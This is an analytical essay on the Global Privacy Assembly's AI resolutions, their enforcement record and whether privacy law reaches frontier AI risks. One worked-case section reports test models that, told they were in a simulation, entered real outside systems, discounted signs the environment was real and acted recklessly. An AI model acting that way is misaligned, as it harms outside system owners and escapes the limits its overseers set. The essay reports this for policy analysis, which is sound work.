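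The signatories called on organisations to build in safeguards from the outset and to approach regulators proactively. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* also says that they aim to share information about their approaches, which can include enforcement, as far as their laws allow, but it does not commit them to investigate together. Global Relay's *Global data regulators raise privacy concerns over AI-generated imagery* notes that the United States, where some of the largest AI companies are based, is not among the signatories. The Canadian, British and Irish investigations of Grok began before the statement, so it did not prompt them.

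Authorities cooperated more closely in an earlier case, the joint investigation of Clearview that the British and Australian authorities opened in 2020. They cited the Assembly's cross-border enforcement arrangement as part of the investigation's framework. That arrangement, which members adopted in 2014, covers practical matters such as how authorities share information about a case. The resolutions on AI contain principles for companies, which are less useful to investigators who need to exchange evidence. So far the Assembly seems to have helped enforcement more by putting authorities in touch with one another than by agreeing on what AI companies should do.

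### Do the texts need to bind?

Critics of non-binding AI principles object that nobody checks compliance and that those who ignore the principles face no consequences. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. He wrote that principles have more effect in medicine because doctors have recognised duties to patients, proven ways to apply the principles, and professional and legal bodies that hold them to account. AI developers had few of these, so he thought agreement on principles could hide serious disagreement about what to do. Mittelstadt was not writing about the Assembly, but participants at its working group's round table in Tunis that year had similar doubts.

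The complaint about monitoring is justified. The Assembly's members made a commitment on enforcement in 2023 but required no report on whether anyone had kept it. By contrast, OpenAI has to send the Canadian authorities evidence every quarter until it has met the commitments it made to them. Those commitments are specific enough to check. For example, OpenAI agreed that within three months it would show people who use ChatGPT without an account a notice, before they type anything, that it may use their chats for training.

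On sanctions, the Assembly's defenders can reply that its members already have binding powers at home, and that a resolution only needs to help them use those powers consistently. Members do have such powers, since the Garante could fine OpenAI and the Irish authority could threaten action under the GDPR. But the cases provide little evidence that the resolutions help members use their powers consistently, because the authorities did not need the resolutions to reach their conclusions and mostly did not mention them.

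The cases also show that legal force does not guarantee results. A court annulled the Italian fine, and Clearview has been fighting orders and fines for years. OpenAI refused to let the four Canadian authorities examine its systems, citing security and confidentiality, so they could not directly assess how well its safeguards worked. A company that can refuse regulators during a formal investigation can also refuse the outside auditors that the Assembly's members called for in 2023, whose only authority would come from a resolution.

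Another objection is that several of the rights in the Assembly's texts apply only where national law already provides them. In the Canadian investigation, differences in law led to different conclusions even within one country. The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent to train future models on web data, because its new tool masks personal details and more people now know how companies train AI. The authorities in British Columbia and Alberta could not accept this, because their statutes allow a company to assume consent only in narrow circumstances, such as when people voluntarily hand over data for an obvious purpose, regardless of how familiar the public is with AI. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for its scraped data and could not do so.

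All four authorities had the same facts, and the Assembly's resolution would not have settled their disagreement, because it requires a legal basis but does not specify when consent counts as one. Philippe Dufresne, the federal commissioner and the Assembly's current chair, said in a news release from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the ChatGPT case was further evidence that Canada needs to modernise its privacy laws.

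The same disagreement supports a reply to the critics that, without a non-binding text, there would often realistically have been no common text at all. If four Canadian authorities cannot agree on what counts as consent, authorities from over 90 countries would struggle to write a detailed rule that suits them all. The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that states often choose soft law because it is easier to agree on, requires them to give up less sovereignty and lets them learn before they commit. The Assembly's members have another reason to choose it, because regulators cannot conclude a treaty for their countries.

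This is a good defence of the regulators but a weaker one of their governments, which can make treaties and have done so, including Convention 108 and the Council of Europe's AI convention. It also does not excuse the lack of monitoring, since monitoring needs no treaty. The programme for the Assembly's November 2026 meeting, IAPP's *GPA in Action* (2026), included a session on how the Assembly was evolving as the world moved from "theoretical guidelines to active enforcement". Members could, with little effort, report each year which of their decisions had drawn on a resolution and why. If most reported none, they would at least know that the resolutions needed to be more specific.

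## The 2025 and 2026 resolutions and the criticism that they miss frontier AI risks

By 2025 the Assembly's members were writing narrower texts on AI. In Seoul that September they adopted three resolutions, on the data companies use to train AI models, human oversight of decisions, and digital education. The Future of Privacy Forum noted the change of focus. Members had adopted seven resolutions in 2023 and five in 2024, on subjects as varied as surveillance and health research, but the three from Seoul were almost entirely about AI. In Brussels in November 2026 members turned to AI agents and AI in schools.

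The Seoul texts give organisations that handle personal data more guidance. They do less to address the second main criticism of the Assembly, that the worst dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) may not involve personal data.

### Training data

Australia's privacy regulator sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's 2025 resolution on training data, with fifteen co-sponsors. Members had already written in 2023 that a company needs a legal basis to use personal data from public web pages. The 2025 resolution adds that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis" and that any assessment of whether a company has one must take account of people's reasonable expectations of privacy.

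For example, a politician who posts a speech online probably expects strangers to copy and analyse it. A patient who describes an illness on a support forum probably doesn't expect an AI company to train on the post, even though anyone can open the page. But the test protects people less as companies copy more of the web, because people come to expect the copying. Canada's federal commissioner reasoned somewhat like this about implied consent in the ChatGPT case.

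Members also asked whether a company needs personal data for training at all. A hospital forecasting demand for beds may need only daily totals. A general-purpose chatbot is a much harder case, because text on the web is full of names and personal stories. For such cases, members suggested reducing the data instead, for instance by replacing names with codes. They wrote only that "consideration should be given" to these options, so a company can consider them and decide against them. But it should also document the steps it took to comply, which gives a regulator a record to examine.

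Members also raised two new points. They were worried about companies distilling data from existing AI models, since this can pass personal data from one model to the next without a legal basis. And they wanted safeguards to detect attempts to extract personal data from a trained model, whereas in 2023 they had asked more generally for measures against such attacks.

Members resolved to coordinate their enforcement efforts on generative AI and to apply a consistent standard to training. In 2023 they had only called on one another to coordinate. They still did not name a lead authority, set a timetable or choose a first case.

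### Human oversight

Canada's federal commissioner, acting on behalf of the AI working group, submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's resolution on human oversight. Members distinguished human oversight, which runs throughout a decision process, from human review, which takes place after the decision, when the person affected can give their side. They listed six considerations that may determine whether oversight is meaningful.

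| Consideration | What the organisation should ensure |
|---|---|
| Agency | Overseers can act independently, without fear of repercussions |
| Clarity of role | They know whether to assess a decision, accept or change a recommendation, or treat the output as one input among many |
| Knowledge and expertise | They understand the subject, the system's limits and their own tendency to trust it |
| Resources | They have enough time, a reasonable workload, and information about the system's training and logic |
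| Timing and effectiveness | They can step in before the decision affects anyone |
| Evaluation and accountability | Managers judge them on their diligence, not on the outcome, and the organisation remains responsible |

This matters legally because some privacy laws restrict fully automated decisions. Members noted that a decision counts as fully automated if human oversight is not meaningful. An employer can't avoid such a law by having someone click "approve" on every rejection the software proposes.

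Members suggested using "secret shopping" to check whether overseers are paying attention. In this method, an organisation plants wrong decisions among the real ones. Suppose a bank slips 50 unjustified loan refusals into its staff's queue. If they catch 45, the oversight is probably working, but if they catch only five, it is mostly ineffective. The method is inexpensive and produces a figure that a regulator could request, although it only tests for the kinds of mistake that the bank thought to plant.

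Members also admitted that meaningful oversight may sometimes be impossible because a system makes decisions too quickly for people to check each one. If a platform's software makes a million decisions a day and each check takes two minutes, checking them all would take more than 4,000 full-time staff. Members suggested alternatives such as checking a sample. Four or five people could check 1,000 decisions a day, enough to detect a 3% error rate. But an error that happens once a day has a one in 1,000 chance of being in that day's sample. Sampling therefore suits frequent, moderate errors but is a poor defence against a single disastrous one, which is what people who study frontier AI worry about most.

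### The US abstentions

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and brings many privacy cases, abstained from both resolutions. Each text records the abstention at the end without giving a reason. The Future of Privacy Forum found no other abstention in the public documents from Seoul.

Federal policy may explain this, since the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of earlier FTC investigations that might burden AI innovation. Another possible reason is that the United States has no general federal privacy law, so "legal basis" has no clear equivalent there. Both explanations are guesses. The FTC still takes part in international privacy work and will chair the 2027 meeting of the G7 countries' data protection authorities, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7* (2026). But members promised to coordinate enforcement on generative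 AI without the FTC's support, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in the United States.

### The Brussels resolutions of November 2026

Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale a scuola tutelare i dati degli studenti* (2026) reports that members adopted four resolutions in Brussels. CNIL's *AI and Education* (2026) lists their subjects as agentic AI, AI in education, privacy-enhancing technologies, and data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing.

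The G7 authorities discussed AI agents in June 2026 and noted that people intervene less and less in the agents' decisions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The Assembly adopted its own resolution on the subject five months later.

The education resolution has eleven principles, the first of which is that the child's best interests should be a primary consideration. Others cover privacy by design, limits on how long schools and suppliers keep data, automated decisions, and the contracts under which schools buy AI products. According to Italian headlines collected by Zazoom, the specific demands include that nobody use pupils' data for advertising, and that chatbots neither pretend to be human nor go along with whatever pupils want. A chatbot can flatter a child without mishandling any data, so members were evidently willing to look beyond data handling when they saw a risk to children.

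They made six commitments: to raise awareness, encourage further guidelines, promote the resolution, work with international organisations and NGOs, share resources, and emphasise the need for a legal framework on AI in education. None of the six, as CNIL summarises them, is about enforcement, and the last is also a concession that a resolution alone is not enough.

### The argument that privacy rules have limited reach over frontier AI

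Researchers who study frontier AI are concerned about three dangers in particular that need not involve personal data, and so may fall outside data protection law:

- loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it;
- cyberattacks that a model carries out or helps with;
- misuse of a model to develop weapons, such as biological ones.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and the capabilities can spread quickly. None of these problems depends on whose data went into the model. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that existing governance initiatives "barely address autonomous systems".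 Both papers are about AI governance in general, not the Assembly. When the Future of Privacy Forum listed what members had left out in Seoul, it named regulatory sandboxes and the simplification of rules, but not frontier safety.

Applied to the Assembly, the argument is strongest for weapons. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a dangerous pathogen, privacy law governs how the company stores the conversation, but not whether the chatbot should answer. Privacy law may even make such users harder to detect, because the company has to read and keep some chats to find them, while data minimisation pushes it to keep less. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since most computer systems worth attacking hold personal data.

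### A worked case: Anthropic's security tests

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

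Suppose first that a model in such a test reaches a shop's customer records. Under the Assembly's 2023 resolution, the developer should have assessed the privacy risks beforehand and have records that an authority can inspect. Under the 2025 resolution, it would need a legal basis to train future models on the test logs, which now contain the customers' details. National law gives these principles force. In the EU, the shop would normally have to report the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put its customers at risk. If the GDPR covered the developer's test, the authority could also investigate the developer, order it to delete the data and fine it.

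If the model instead enters a server that holds only machine settings, its behaviour is the same and just as worrying, but there is no customer to notify and probably no case for a data protection authority to pursue. The oversight resolution does not help much either, because members wrote it for decisions that affect individuals, such as a refused loan. The 2023 demand that systems be "both legal and safe" would cover the incident if taken literally, but members set no test for whether a system meets it.

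The AI Act's systemic risk duties do not depend on personal data. They apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its recitals mention all three of the dangers above. A developer has four additional duties:

1. to evaluate the model, including by testing it as an adversary would;
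2. to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
3. to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
4. to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

In the second version of the case, the AI Office could therefore ask why the model ignored signs that the server was real, and what the developer has changed since. The first duty is also why companies run such tests, since they can hardly find out whether a model can break into computers without letting it try.

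Even so, the Act may not cover everything. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model enters a server but leaves it intact, the incident might not qualify. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests like Anthropic's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption is harder to invoke for a model that the company already sells. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies.

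### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of the Assembly can point out that its members already call for impact assessments, security measures and outside audits, which could catch some frontier risks by accident. An engineer checking a test environment for privacy leaks might well notice that it has a live internet connection. But the security principles mainly protect data and AI systems from attackers, whereas in Anthropic's tests outsiders needed protection from the AI system. The audits, as members described them in 2023, would check for inaccuracy and bias, not for an ability to break into computers.

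A better reply is that data protection authorities can act now, under laws that companies already know. Ireland's Data Protection Commission kept private messages out of AI training through talks alone. Several companies also promised it that they would not train on sensitive information such as health data, and talks on this and other issues continue. Agents do much of their work inside people's accounts, so many of their failures will involve personal data and fall within an authority's powers. In countries with no regulator for frontier AI, data protection authorities may be the only bodies overseeing agents.

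But existing privacy law may fit AI agents badly even where it applies. The legal scholar Timo Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), argues that agents challenge the law's assumptions about consent, purpose limitation and the line between personal and non-personal data. For instance, an agent asked to organise a wedding might decide by itself to search the user's old emails for the guests' dietary needs, which can reveal an illness or a religion. Nobody specified that purpose in advance, and the guests never agreed to the search.

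The authorities can also reply that frontier safety is not their job. Their statutes give them powers over personal data, and few of their staff are trained to judge whether a model could help to make a weapon. This is a convincing answer to anyone who blames the regulators, but a less convincing defence of the Assembly's broader statements. Its 2018 warning that AI "may affect all humanity", for example, could lead a government to think that privacy regulators are already dealing with the whole subject.

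The training data resolution supports a division of labour, because in it members highlighted the "constrained resources" of data protection authorities compared with those of the companies developing AI. They gave no figures, and regulators have an interest in saying that they need more money, but the AI working group's shortage of contributors and the length of the Canadian ChatGPT investigation support their point. The same shortage weakens the claim that authorities can act now, because they need enough staff to use their legal powers effectively.

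This affects small authorities most. Guernsey Press reported that Guernsey's authority led a panel at the Brussels meeting on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI and why partnerships matter for new and smaller ones. An office that small will not test frontier models for hacking ability, but it could pass a worrying report to a body that does. Neither Seoul text mentions the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models. Agreeing when to refer cases to such bodies would cost little and require no new powers over frontier AI.
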